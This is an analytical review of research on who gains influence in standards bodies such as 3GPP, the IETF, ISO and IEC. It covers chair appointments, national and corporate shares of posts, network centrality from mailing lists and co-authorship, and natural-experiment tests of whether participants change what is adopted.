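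The chair of an ISO technical committee must "act in a purely international capacity", as Tom Barrett notes in the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). A draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee's participating members, and fails if a quarter of all votes are against it. These voting rules stop a chair from pushing through a text that most countries dislike, but they are a weaker check on what a chair keeps out, since countries can only vote on the text they are given.

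A chair's neutrality is hard to enforce. A 3GPP member who doubts a chair's impartiality can have the objection recorded and take it to the partnership's coordinating group. IETF participants have accused chairs of favouring solutions that their employers preferred, but in the cases Baron and Kanevskaia examined, the appeal bodies found no conflict of interest. The chairs may have behaved well, or the appeal bodies may defer to chairs too readily. Baron and Kanevskaia say it is difficult to verify whether chairs respect their duty to the organisation.

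### Personal record or employer

Neutrality rules would offer little protection if companies could choose the chairs. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, asked whether people become chairs because of who they are or because of who employs them. They collected 310,685 attendance records, covering 43,209 people, from 3GPP meetings between 1999 and early 2019 and IETF meetings between 1994 and 2019. They also identified 1,286 people who had served as chair, vice-chair or convenor, but did not study editors.

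Five companies had the most attendees overall: Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm. Between 2014 and 2017, their employees made up 25% of attendees and 45% of chairs at 3GPP, and 15% of attendees and 32% of chairs at the IETF. The twenty largest affiliations together held 82% of 3GPP chairs. (Intel, one of the twenty, has funded Baron's research centre, as Qualcomm has.)

But chairs also had much stronger personal records. The average 3GPP chair had been to 113 meetings and had about 15 recent patent families, while the average attendee had been to 57 meetings and had four. IETF chairs had written 12 RFCs on average, compared with two for attendees.

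To separate the two explanations, Baron and Kanevskaia treated everyone who had attended in the year before each new appointment as a possible candidate for it. They used a conditional logit model, which estimates how each characteristic changes a candidate's chance of appointment relative to the other candidates for the same position. The figures below, calculated from their coefficients, show how many times as likely employees of top-five companies were to become chair as employees of other companies.

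| Compared with an employee of | No controls | Controlling for personal record | Also controlling for employer's involvement in standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP: another top-twenty company | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3GPP: a company outside the top twenty | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| IETF: another top-twenty company | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| IETF: a company outside the top twenty | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

At 3GPP, personal record accounts for much of the large companies' advantage, and the rest is not statistically significant. At the IETF, Baron and Kanevskaia report a statistically significant advantage even after accounting for personal record, but it is the advantage of the top five companies over the rest of the top twenty. The remaining advantage over smaller companies is slight.

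Recent attendance matters more than a candidate's employer. At 3GPP, each extra working-group meeting a candidate had attended in the past year multiplied their chance of selection by about 1.8, so two extra meetings raised it more than working for a top-five company did. At the IETF, one extra general meeting roughly tripled a candidate's chance.

However, employers usually pay for the travel and working time. If a company sends the same engineer to every meeting for ten years, the engineer builds the record that later wins the chair, and in the model, that record counts as the engineer's own. Baron and Kanevskaia acknowledge that they cannot separate innate ability from experience that an employer made possible. They argue that the experience still belongs to the individual, who can take it to another job. That is a fair point about a chair's independence, but it is less reassuring about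 the influence of money, since a rich company can train experienced people or hire them.

Baron and Kanevskaia also tracked people who changed employers, to see whether the same person was more likely to become a chair while working for a leading company. They found no consistent effect at 3GPP, but at the IETF, moving to a top-five company seemed to help. The evidence for this is strongest when all job changes are included, but some companies may hire people who are already about to become chairs. So they separately analyzed people whose employer changed through a merger or similar corporate event, which an engineer's prospects of becoming a chair are unlikely to have caused. In that sample of only 289 people, the IETF effect was still positive but only borderline significant. In the analysis of whole careers, they describe the top-five effect as significant at the 10% level, but the t-statistic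 in their table, 1.53, is too low for that.

The contrast between the two bodies is surprising, because 3GPP participants openly represent companies and IETF participants are supposed to speak for themselves. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's balance rules may hold back the largest companies. That is plausible, but their 3GPP model covers only 110 appointments, against 585 at the IETF, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. They also could not formally compare the size of the effects. The study is good evidence that companies cannot simply get an inexperienced employee appointed as chair, but it does not cover how chairs behave once appointed.

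### The IETF's limit on shared employers

The IETF has one explicit rule against concentration, but it applies two steps above the working-group chair. A nominating committee proposes candidates for the organisation's leadership, including the area directors, who appoint the chairs. The current committee has seven area-director posts to fill, along with six seats on the Internet Architecture Board and one on the IETF Trust (IETF, *NomCom 2026–2027*, 2026).

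Each year, the organisers draw ten voting members at random from a pool of volunteers. No more than two may have the same primary affiliation. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713; Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the rules. The IETF restated the limit in RFC 9389 in 2023, and it is still in force. The current committee's chair, Mishra, wrote in *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) that members were selected by going down the random list with the limit in mind.

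Without the two-seat limit, a company whose employees made up 30% of a large pool would get three or more of the ten seats in about 60% of random draws. Even with the limit, five companies with two seats each could fill the committee. The rule also doesn't cap the number of area directors or working-group chairs from one company, and it relies on people stating their primary affiliation accurately.

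### Chinese participants and Chinese companies

Much of the recent interest in chairs comes from American concern about China, particularly Huawei. How many chairs count as Chinese depends on whether one goes by where they live or who employs them.

In Baron and Kanevskaia's 2014–2017 data, people living in China made up 19% of attendees but only 8% of chairs at 3GPP, and 9% of attendees but 4% of chairs at the IETF. Europeans made up 34% of attendees but 59% of chairs at 3GPP, and North Americans made up 38% of attendees but 61% of chairs at the IETF. In their 2023 chapter, Baron and Kanevskaia found the same shortfall of Chinese chairs at the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi.

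Yet Huawei had more attendees than any other organisation at each of the three bodies and, like other large companies, more than its share of chairs. The two findings are compatible because Huawei also employs people outside China. A Huawei engineer living in Sweden counts as European in the first comparison and as a Huawei employee in the second. Huawei has also recruited far more people with previous standards experience than any other company. Since experience is the best predictor of appointment, Baron and Kanevskaia expect Huawei's share of chairs to grow.

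At the IETF, the researchers found that employees of seven companies, including Huawei, Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia, were significantly more likely to be appointed. The companies were based in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, so the effect seems to come from being a leading participant, whatever the company's nationality.

At the ITU, by contrast, the Chinese share of leadership posts was growing, according to earlier studies that Baron and Kanevskaia cite. Huawei employees have chaired an ITU study group on multimedia and focus groups on AI standards. Western companies take less interest in the ITU, which may have left more posts open to others.

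### Countries' posts at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC report participation by country, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison between people and employers there. Barrett used annual reports and archived web pages to count posts and memberships over about two decades. To measure leadership, he combined committee secretariats and working-group convenorships at ISO but counted only secretariats at IEC.

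| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| China's ISO leadership posts | 21 (1998) | 373 (2023) |
| China's IEC secretariats | 6 (2012) | 15 (2024) |
| ISO committees in which China is a participating member | 465 (2005) | 763 (2024) |

China now participates in more ISO committees than any major Western country, and has the third-largest number of leadership posts. But members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. Countries outside both China and the OECD held 4.5%, which leaves about 11.5% for China. At IEC, Germany had 38 secretariats in 2024 and the United States had 27, while India had none. The report's summary puts China's growth in leadership at between 5 and 17 times, but the IEC figures show growth of only 2.5 times.

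Barrett also compared posts with research output, measured by patents and by scientific articles. On both measures, China held fewer posts than its output would suggest, and European countries generally held more. He concludes that China's rise mostly reflects its economic growth, but warns that Chinese subsidies may inflate the output figures.

These counts give equal weight to a convenorship on screw threads and one on AI risk. They also attribute every post to a country, though United States Studies Centre interviews with people involved in standards suggested that data on employers would be just as valuable as data on countries. The lack of employer data is a serious limitation for AI safety, because a company with offices in five countries could hold posts attributed to each of them.

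*The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oslo, goes beyond counting posts to examine whether national interests are reflected in what ISO produces. Bjørkholt introduces StanDat, a database of standards, committee membership and certification built largely from ISO's web pages. Because ISO's site lists only current members, Bjørkholt recovered earlier membership from archived pages and used rules to fill the gaps, about 28% of cases. Almost 90% of the entries were correct when checked against other documents.

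Bjørkholt then compared the abstracts of ISO standards from 2004 to 2021 with those of patents issued in each country the year before. The texts were more alike for general-purpose technologies, which are useful across many industries. The similarity score was 0.009 higher for a group including electronics, energy and information technology, on a measure that ranged from 0.12 to 0.30. Bjørkholt takes this as a sign that countries try harder to align standards with their own technology when the stakes are high. It could also mean that patents and standards in these fields share more vocabulary or follow the same technical trends.

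A second analysis measured how quickly committees worked, in pages per day, and related this to the trade and political ties between their members. Bjørkholt concludes that these ties systematically affect the process. About 37% of the variation in speed was between committees. Leadership could explain some of that, but so could a committee's subject or habits. StanDat can therefore help to identify unusually slow committees, but further research would be needed to find out whether the chair contributed to the delay.

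### Whether office brings power

Several think tanks doubt that China's growing number of posts amounts to control. Carnegie Endowment (2023) accepts only parts of the popular account that China is taking over standards bodies. The Atlantic Council argues that these bodies have withstood past government attempts to influence them. Barrett cites a study for NIST that surveyed American industry. It found that, as of 2022, Chinese state-backed participants had gained little effective influence at ISO and IEC, despite taking part more and submitting more. The study reported greater concern about the ITU, where participants complained of dozens of low-quality proposals.

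A chair's power is probably limited, because members can object and countries can vote a draft down. Even a skilful chair is unlikely to rescue a proposal that most members oppose. Bjørkholt describes how China lobbied hard in 2006 for its own wireless encryption system, WAPI, but the vote went to IEEE's rival system.

Most clauses are never tested so clearly, though. Any competent chair will reach the same result when everyone agrees, but when a group is divided or tired, a lot depends on who ends the discussion and who writes up the compromise. Oxford Information Labs reports that anonymous standards insiders describe Chinese representatives as astute in using process for strategic advantage. Readers cannot check those accounts, and using process well does not prove that someone changed a text, but the accounts do suggest that procedure is worth studying. Holding office may make no difference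 to nineteen clauses and settle the twentieth, and a general survey of participants could easily miss that effect.

To find out whether chairing a group brings power, researchers would have to compare contested proposals with uncontested ones under different chairs. Mergers offer one way to do this. When Nokia bought Alcatel-Lucent, any chair on Alcatel-Lucent's staff got a new employer but kept the same group and experience. An analyst could check whether proposals from Nokia's original staff then did better in those groups than elsewhere. If chairing brings power, the improvement should appear mainly in proposals that other members had objected to. If there were enough contested proposals and no improvement, the case that chairing doesn't bring power would be much stronger.

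Close elections at 3GPP could provide a similar test if researchers could get the ballot counts. Companies whose candidates barely won should otherwise be fairly similar to those whose candidates barely lost, so a later difference in how their contested proposals fared would suggest that holding the office had an effect.

Neither test would detect a proposal that the chair kept off the agenda. For that, researchers would need the requests for meeting time as well as the published agenda. To study editors, they would need to compare each decision in the minutes with the corresponding sentence in the next draft, and check whether departures from the decisions tended to favour the editor's employer. Researchers could try this at the IETF, but not with the records that JTC 21 makes public.

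## Network analysis of mailing lists, co-authorship and alliances

A person can be very influential in a standards group without chairing it. For example, the chair may try out every difficult compromise on the same veteran engineer before a meeting. Researchers use network analysis to look for such people. They turn records of who worked with whom into a network, then calculate each person's or company's centrality, meaning how well placed they are in it.

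Network analysis needs detailed records, so most of the research is about the IETF. Perkins and colleagues report that the IETF's public archive held about 3 million emails from almost 1,400 mailing lists by March 2026.

### From records to a network

A network consists of nodes and the ties between them. The researcher has to decide whether the nodes are people or employers, and what counts as a tie.

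| Tie | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | One person answered another's email | The reply may be a thank-you, a correction or an attack |
| Shared thread | Two people posted in the same discussion | They may have ignored each other |
| Co-authorship | Two people signed the same document | Leaves out everyone who only commented |
| Shared committee | Two people belong to the same group | Ties every member to every other |

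Shared committee membership is the easiest type of tie to find and the least informative. Linking every pair of members on a 40-person committee produces 780 ties, even if only five members ever speak.

Khare, Karan and colleagues (2022), in *The Web We Weave*, linked two IETF participants if one had replied to the other on any public list in the previous five years. Barnes, Karan and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy*, also used replies, but kept the direction and date of each one and looked at one year at a time. *The WebStand Project* (Nguyen, Vion and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for studying W3C's lists. It uses a stricter rule, under which two people are "in discussion" only if each has answered the other more than once in a thread.

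The choice of time window affects which ties appear in the network. A five-year window keeps two people linked long after they have stopped writing to each other, while a one-year window can miss a partnership that goes quiet between projects.

### Matching names and employers

Someone who posts from a work address and later from a private one will look like two people until the researcher merges the records, which is called entity resolution. Khare's team used a method from McQuistin and colleagues to match 56,733 email addresses to 44,741 people. The IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025 by unique email address, so that figure includes some people twice.

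BigBang, an open-source toolkit for studying mailing lists, automates part of this work. It can download archives from the IETF, W3C, 3GPP and other bodies, flag invalid dates, sort emails into threads and build networks from them. To match names, it uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one name into another. A single change separates "Jon Smith" from "John Smith", who are probably the same person, but also "Wei Li" from "Wei Lu", who are probably different people. On its own, the method can be badly wrong about company names, since "Nokia" is three changes from "Nikon" but six from "Nokia Corp."

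Participants' employers are harder to identify than the participants themselves. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the technical direction of the IETF's work, held a workshop in 2021 on analysing IETF data. The workshop's report, *IAB AID Workshop 2021* (ten Oever, 2022), also known as RFC 9307, explains that IETF participants type their affiliation into an open text field, so spellings vary. There is also no authoritative record of mergers and subsidiaries, so researchers have to compile one by hand. Workshop participants also discussed tracking "indirect" affiliations, such as a university researcher's funding from a company.

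Affiliations are often missing from the data. In *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) identified 73,764 IETF participants between 2001 and 2023 but found an employer for only 41% of them. The gap is probably smaller among the people who most influence the text, because document authors usually state an affiliation, while people who send a single email often don't.

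*Analyzing IETF Data* (Doty, 2021) describes an attempt to fill such gaps using email domains, attendance records, draft authorship and GitHub profiles. Khare's team also fell back on email domains. For addresses at general providers such as Gmail, they entered the person's own name as the organisation, so a Cisco engineer who wrote from a private account could look like a one-person organisation.

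Each affiliation also needs a date. In Zhang's team's data, about 12% of participants with known employers had changed affiliation. If an engineer moved from Cisco to Huawei in 2015 and the researcher uses only the latest employer, the analysis credits Huawei with ties the engineer formed at Cisco. The WebStand team recorded when each job began and ended, when the team learned of it and where the information came from, so that they could correct a date without losing the earlier version.

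### Privacy

IETF participants agree that their emails and administrative records will be public. But merging the records can reveal things that are hard to see in any one, such as everyone a person has worked for or how well they performed as a chair. Perkins and colleagues consider it inappropriate to publish data about specific individuals without their explicit consent, and warn that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may apply even to public data. Doty suggests that researchers share individual records under simple agreements instead of posting them online. According to BigBang's *Datasets* page, the toolkit's public files contain no personally identifiable information, and its developers are working on a GDPR-compliant way to share archives.

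Results reported by company can still identify individuals. The WebStand team anonymized its table of individual posters but noted that all 681 emails from Software AG came from one person, whom any reader could look up in the public archive. On a small AI committee where most companies send one expert, a network map of companies would also identify most of the experts.

Perkins and colleagues also want researchers to document how they matched names and to keep links to the original records, so that others can check the work. This information is hard to publish without exposing individuals. Giving other researchers access under an agreement seems the best compromise, though ordinary readers would still be unable to check the matches.

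### Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality

Three measures of centrality are common. In the formulas below, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if persons $i$ and $j$ have a tie and 0 if they don't.

Degree is the number of people to whom someone has a direct tie:

$$k_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

Betweenness measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other people, $s$ and $t$, the researcher counts the shortest paths between them, $\sigma_{st}$, and the number of those that pass through $i$, $\sigma_{st}(i)$. Adding up the fractions for all pairs gives

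$$b_i = \sum_{s<t;\; s,t \neq i} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for ties to people who are themselves central. Each person's score is proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ties. In a connected network, it is the only eigenvalue that gives everyone a positive score.

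Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla sit on a committee at one standards body and all talk to each other. Dev, Alex and Femi do the same at another body. The only tie between the two groups links Carla and Dev.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector score (Ana = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, Dev | 3 | 6 | 1.41 |
| Ana, Ben, Alex, Femi | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Carla's betweenness is 6 because Ana and Ben can each reach Dev, Alex and Femi only through her. Dev's is also 6, because Alex and Femi can each reach Ana, Ben and Carla only through Dev. The other four people score 0 because they lie on no shortest path between two others. Carla and Dev each have only one more contact than the rest, so betweenness distinguishes them much more clearly than degree does.

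Now suppose that Carla and Dev work for the same company, and the researcher merges them into one node. The other four people form six pairs. Two of the pairs, Ana with Ben and Alex with Femi, talk directly. In each of the other four pairs, the shortest path between the two people runs through the company. A researcher who studied either body alone would miss this. In the first body, for example, Carla's betweenness is 0, the same as Ana's and Ben's.

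The result also depends on matching names and addresses to the right people. If Ana and Alex both post as "A. Kim" and the researcher mistakes them for one person, this fictitious participant gets a betweenness of 2, while Carla and Dev, the real connectors, fall to 0.5 each. A missed match can do as much damage. If Carla writes to Dev from a second address that the researcher fails to link to her, the two bodies appear to have no contact.

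Such errors are especially likely in studies of several standards bodies because, as Perkins and colleagues point out, these bodies have no common identifiers for people or organisations.

### WebStand's early study of W3C

Nguyen, Vion and colleagues (2009), in *Applying an XML Warehouse to Social Network Analysis*, collected 20,697 emails from eight public W3C mailing lists. Between 2002 and 2006, participants on these lists discussed XQuery, a language for searching structured documents, and a related standard. After merging addresses, the researchers counted 2,923 people. Only about 500 had posted more than five times, and the most active had posted 1,077 times.

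The published results are mostly simple counts, though the system could also draw networks of who took part in the same threads. The counts show that the choice of record can change which company appears more involved. Microsoft led in email messages, with 1,547 from 20 people, compared with 978 from 35 people at IBM. But when the team checked who had written 28 related technical reports, IBM had 11 authors on eight final recommendations, while Microsoft had five authors on four.

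Universities were almost absent from both counts, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that corporations seemed to dominate the work. They are probably right about the activity they could trace, but they did not know who employed many of the less active participants, because 111 people posted from Yahoo addresses and 101 from Hotmail.

### The IETF's email network

Khare and colleagues had much more data, with a network of replies covering 22,138 people, 840 mailing lists and about a million emails from 2000 to 2019. Around 80% of participants had exchanged emails with fewer than 15 others, while 5% to 10% had done so with more than 40. The 10% of participants with the highest betweenness sent nearly 44% of the emails. They also worked in more technical areas than other participants and typically stayed in the top 10% for at least six or seven years.

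The team removed the most central people from the network to test how much the IETF relied on this core. For 2000–2004, removing about 5% of participants was enough to cut the largest connected group by more than half. For 2015–2019, the same effect took about 15%. Khare and colleagues take this as a sign that the community has become more resilient and its influence less centralised.

The first conclusion is better supported than the second. If the most central people left, others would presumably start writing to each other, so the test probably overstates the immediate damage in both periods. The trend still shows that participants now have more alternative routes to one another, but this does not mean that power over the text is as widely spread as conversation.

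The team also ranked people by eigenvector centrality. The correlations between these rankings and the betweenness rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The team called this very strong and used only betweenness from then on. But two rankings with a correlation of 0.51 can still differ a lot, and some of the people in the top tenth would probably change with the measure.

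### Chairs in the email network

Barnes and colleagues asked how position in the IETF's hierarchy affects communication. They started with 989,911 replies among 23,741 people. Reliable dates for working-group chairs begin only in June 2012, so the final analysis covers 557,236 replies among 10,319 people from then to April 2021. They compared chairs, area directors and regular participants, who had never held either post.

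Chairs' share of active participants rose from 6% to 10%, and their share of emails from 25% to 35%. The number of people serving as chairs hardly changed, so their growing share of participants seems to come largely from a fall in the number of other participants. Chairs also started between 30% and 50% of discussion threads. Area directors, who made up about 0.5% of participants, started between 5% and 10% of threads.

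Barnes and colleagues then looked at sequences of three replies. Chairs and area directors appeared more often in sequences where several replies went to one person, while regular participants appeared more often in three-way conversations. More emails also went up the hierarchy than down it, especially from regular participants to chairs. The team interprets these patterns as a sign that senior people encourage others to speak.

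Much of the upward flow of replies could also be explained by who starts threads. The network leaves out the first email in a thread if it went to the whole list. A chair who asks a list for comments and gets ten answers therefore receives ten upward ties and sends none downward, whether or not the chair pays attention to the answers. Barnes and colleagues recognise that starting threads partly explains the inward pattern of replies.

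They also found that when a chair was active in one six-month period, the chair's contacts tended to be active in the next. This association was stronger for chairs than for regular participants, although it briefly reversed in 2016. Chairs may draw people into the work, but a controversial draft would also keep a chair and their contacts busy for a year, and the study did not examine what the emails were about.

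### Co-authors and alliances

Email shows who talks to whom, but co-authorship is better evidence of an alliance, because both people have put their names to the same text. The two networks overlap only partly. Khare and colleagues compared the fifth of participants with the highest betweenness in each network. Depending on the period, between 48% and 67% of the leading co-authors were also among the leading emailers. Even among people in both groups, the rankings correlated at only about 0.3. Restricting the comparison to people near the top lowers the correlation somewhat, but a study of emails would still identify a partly different set of people from a study of documents.

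Choosing a different type of tie may even reverse a trend. In *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* (2021), Weyrauch and Winzen built a network of RFC co-authors and found growing concentration around a few companies. This fits the authorship shares that McQuistin's team reported.

| Study | Records | Period | Concentration |
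|---|---|---|---|
| Khare and colleagues | Replies between people | 2000–2019 | Falling |
| Weyrauch and Winzen | RFC co-authorship, by organisation | 1991–2018 | Rising |
| Zhang and colleagues | Organisations' participation | 2001–2023 | Roughly stable |

All three could be right. Conversation on the lists may have spread out while a few companies employed more of the people who finished documents. The measures also differ. Weyrauch and Winzen compared the most central organisations with the median one and found that the gap had widened continuously since 1991. They suggest that the network's growth may be causing this. A larger network has more pairs of organisations for a central one to lie between, so the gap in raw betweenness can widen even if the network keeps the same shape. Their finding that six companies' share of authors grew from about a quarter to over 35% does not have this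 problem.

Many alliances include people from different companies. Khare's team counted 772 drafts with authors from more than one organisation in 2000–2004 and 3,083 in 2015–2019. Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper compete, but their employees often wrote drafts together. Huawei's pattern of collaboration also persisted in 2020 and 2021, after the United States put the company on a trade blacklist.

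Weyrauch and Winzen tested more generally whether politics shapes these partnerships, using a statistical model of how shared characteristics affect the chance that two people become co-authors. Working for organisations based in countries with similar political systems made a slight difference, but this largely disappeared when they excluded the many participants from US organisations. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that IETF engineers divide into national blocs, though it classifies people by their employer's headquarters rather than by where they live.

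People with more collaborators are not necessarily more successful in standards organizations. Pandya's (2025) dissertation on the IETF, *Study of Social Networks in Standard Development Organizations*, found that people with smaller, more selective networks published more than those with large ones. People whose partners varied in leadership status also published more. *Individual Success in Standard-Setting Organizations Through Collaboration Networks* (Pandya and Borwankar, 2025) used co-authorship data from 2010 to 2019 and found that success rises with the number of collaborators up to a point and then falls.

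The results also depended on the type of centrality measured. In the dissertation, high betweenness across the whole IETF was associated with more publications, while connecting people within one's immediate circle was associated with fewer. A measure closely related to eigenvector centrality had no significant association. A study that reported only one measure could therefore have concluded that connections help, hurt or don't matter, depending on which it chose.

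It is unclear how far networks cause any of this. A good writer may finish documents with two trusted colleagues, while a document on a difficult topic may need ten co-authors and still fail. Publications are also a poor measure of influence over a safety standard, because a participant who gets one bad clause removed may never appear as an author.

Companies form alliances outside standards bodies too, in industry consortia like those that Leiponen studied, and IETF records do not show these ties.

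### From centrality to influence

Busy moderators can look central even if they have little influence. Suppose a chair asks whether anyone objects to a draft, and ten people who never write to each other reply "no". The chair is on the only path between each of the 45 pairs of repliers, and so has the highest betweenness possible in that group, even if the chair changed nothing in the draft.

At the IETF, this effect seems to add to chairs' centrality without explaining most of it. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of working-group chairs were already in the top fifth of the email network in the year before their first appointment, and that their centrality rose further in the year after. Barnes and colleagues found a similar pattern. New chairs sent an average of 67 emails in the year before their appointment and 77 in the year after, while the average number they received rose from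 70 to 86. A researcher could remove the distortion by excluding procedural emails, such as calls for consensus, and recalculating everyone's score.

Private conversations are harder to account for. Two companies might agree on a clause over dinner and have a junior engineer post it the next day. The archive would then contain one email from the engineer and no tie between the people who made the deal. Barnes and colleagues argue that private discussions are likely to lead to public ones eventually, because official decisions happen on the lists. The decision may become public that way, but that doesn't help identify who was behind it. Some of the discussion has also moved to GitHub, and Perkins and colleagues say the IETF has no complete list of the repositories its groups use.

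The best evidence linking centrality to results is Khare and colleagues' model of whether working groups adopt drafts. It covers 11,632 drafts, of which groups adopted 17%. They calculated each author's centrality from the five years before submission, so that discussion of the draft itself could not inflate it. A model using only the authors' centrality scored 0.655, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model using only the words in emails about the draft scored slightly higher, at 0.681, and one using all the information scored 0.744.

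The centrality of a draft's best-connected author was one of the strongest individual predictors of adoption the team found. An increase of one standard deviation in centrality raised the odds of adoption by about 18%, which would take a typical draft's chances from 17% to between 19% and 20%. Drafts were also more likely to be adopted if they had a Cisco or AT&T author, and less likely if they had a China Mobile author.

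Khare and colleagues conclude that influential authors increase a draft's chances, but their model cannot establish this. It omits whether an author chairs a working group, although many central people do and chairs decide which drafts to adopt. Well-connected authors may also write better drafts. Someone who has spent ten years on a mailing list will usually know which proposals the group is likely to accept, and may not write the others.

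## Tests of whether a participant changes what is adopted

Khare's 2022 model could not rule out that well-connected authors succeed because they write better drafts. Every correlation between activity and success has this problem, because companies with many skilled engineers tend to file more and better proposals.

Suppose company A files 100 proposals, of which 60 are strong, and company B files 40, of which 10 are strong. The working group approves half of the strong proposals and a tenth of the weak ones, regardless of who filed them. A gets 34 approvals, a rate of 34%, and B gets eight, a rate of 20%. A has more approvals and a higher approval rate, even though the group did not favour it.

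A natural experiment can help separate influence from ability. It is an event that changes one thing about the participants for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals, such as a clerical error that removes a famous engineer's name from some drafts but not others. Researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group. The unaffected group provides an estimate of what would have happened without the event.

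### How companies choose their projects

At 3GPP, a new feature starts as a work item, which needs the support of at least four members. The supporters share the drafting of the specification. *Collaboration and Networking in Cooperative Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2009) examines which work items 44 firms chose to support between 2000 and 2003, out of 62 consecutive items on radio access.

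For each firm's choice about whether to join, Bar and Leiponen built the network of firms twice, once with the firm as a supporter and once without its support, and kept every other firm's choice the same. The difference between the two networks is the connections the firm would gain by joining. If it joins three firms it has never worked with, it gains three direct ties. If one of those three has worked with five others, the joining firm also gains up to five indirect ties. Bar and Leiponen assume that only direct ties take effort to set up.

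Bar and Leiponen found that firms took these connections into account, and that indirect connections brought significant benefits. Firms were also more likely to support a work item when their technology differed from the proposer's and when they had fewer ties to the proposer through outside industry groups. Bar and Leiponen conclude that most firms join to exchange information and gain access to skills they lack. Patents cannot be the main motive for most firms, since only 18 had declared essential patents for this generation of technology by 2005.

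This explains why companies take part, but not what they achieve. It also means that a simple comparison of supporters with other firms would mislead, because firms pick work items where the partners are useful to them, and their success on those items partly reflects the partners. The proposer also informally suggests a list of supporters before the formal proposal, and a firm may be on it because it was already influential.

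### A merger of industry groups

Many companies in 3GPP also belong to industry consortia, where they can agree on a technical position before the formal meeting. Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, compared 122 member firms and found that those in more consortia had more influence by several measures. Each extra membership was associated with about 25% more posts as chair or vice-chair, after controlling for firm size, patents, private alliances and industry. Firms in more consortia also had a higher share of their change requests approved.

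Leiponen compared firms at one point in time and said the comparisons could not show causation. A company that cares a great deal about mobile standards will join more consortia and also put more work into its change requests. The sample covered about half of 3GPP's member firms and probably over-represented large, successful ones, because information on small private firms was harder to find.

Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, tested whether ties between firms affect their work in 3GPP by following firms over time and using two outside events, a merger of consortia and the entry of Asian firms. When two consortia merge, a member of one gains ties to the members of the other, even if it had not planned to seek them. If its work in 3GPP then changes more than that of firms the merger did not affect, the new ties are a likely cause.

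Leiponen found that taking part in consortia increased firms' contributions to new specifications, and that connections made there helped them with change requests to existing ones. The second finding is closer to influence over the text, since contributions are a measure of activity, but it is less settled. In the working-paper version, also called *Competing through cooperation*, change requests depended on how central a firm was in 3GPP's own committees, and outside alliances only "may" have helped.

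Neither event was random. Large members can push for a merger of consortia, and they may do so when they are preparing a major effort in 3GPP. New firms bring technology and customers as well as contacts, so their arrival could change what the group wants to standardise. The study is still better evidence than the 2005 comparison, because a firm's general ability is unlikely to change in the year its consortium merges with another.

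Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, later used a merger to study patents as well. They combined the membership of 32 consortia from 2000 to 2005 with citations in patents that firms had declared essential to a 3G standard. Firms in the same consortium became more likely to build on each other's inventions. The effect was particularly strong in technical consortia and in those allied with 3GPP, and it did not appear in formal standards bodies or in patents unrelated to the standard. The result suggests that consortia shape the options a committee later chooses from, although the study measured patent citations rather than the text of the specification.

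### Hidden names at the IETF

The IETF announces each new draft in an email to a public list. Around 2000, the number of drafts was growing quickly, and the clerical staff who typed the announcements sometimes replaced some of the authors' names with "et al.", mostly in the rush before meetings. Anyone could still find the full list on the draft's front page.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit to measure how much a well-known name helps. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired a working group. Their main sample was 3,719 drafts that individuals submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003, of which 6.9% became RFCs.

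Drafts from the pre-meeting rush may be less polished or get less attention, which could skew a simple comparison of drafts with hidden and visible chairs. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore estimated the rush's effect from drafts with no chair among the authors. The publication rates below are based on their estimates.

| | Chair among the authors | No chair among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| All names shown | 15.5% | 5.5% |
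| Chair's name hidden, or other names hidden if there was no chair | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Drop | 11.6 points | 5.0 points |

The drop was 6.6 points larger when the hidden name belonged to a chair. Drafts showing a chair's name had a 10-point advantage over drafts without a chair, so the visible name accounts for about two thirds of that advantage. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts the share at up to three quarters.

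This is a large effect for such a small change, since readers could see who wrote the draft by opening it. The likely explanation is that many never did, because the IETF was receiving about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each. When a chair's name was visible, participants discussed the draft on more mailing lists. The draft also seemed to get more replies and more revisions, though those estimates were less certain. A little early attention may be enough to keep an author working on a draft that would otherwise expire.

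The main weakness is the small number of cases. Staff hid a chair's name on only 127 of these drafts, and about five of those (3.9%) became RFCs. The estimates imply that about 13 would have if hiding the name had no effect. A handful of decisions on individual drafts could therefore change the result noticeably. However, measuring status by the number of RFCs an author had already published, which varies more between authors, gave the same two-thirds share.

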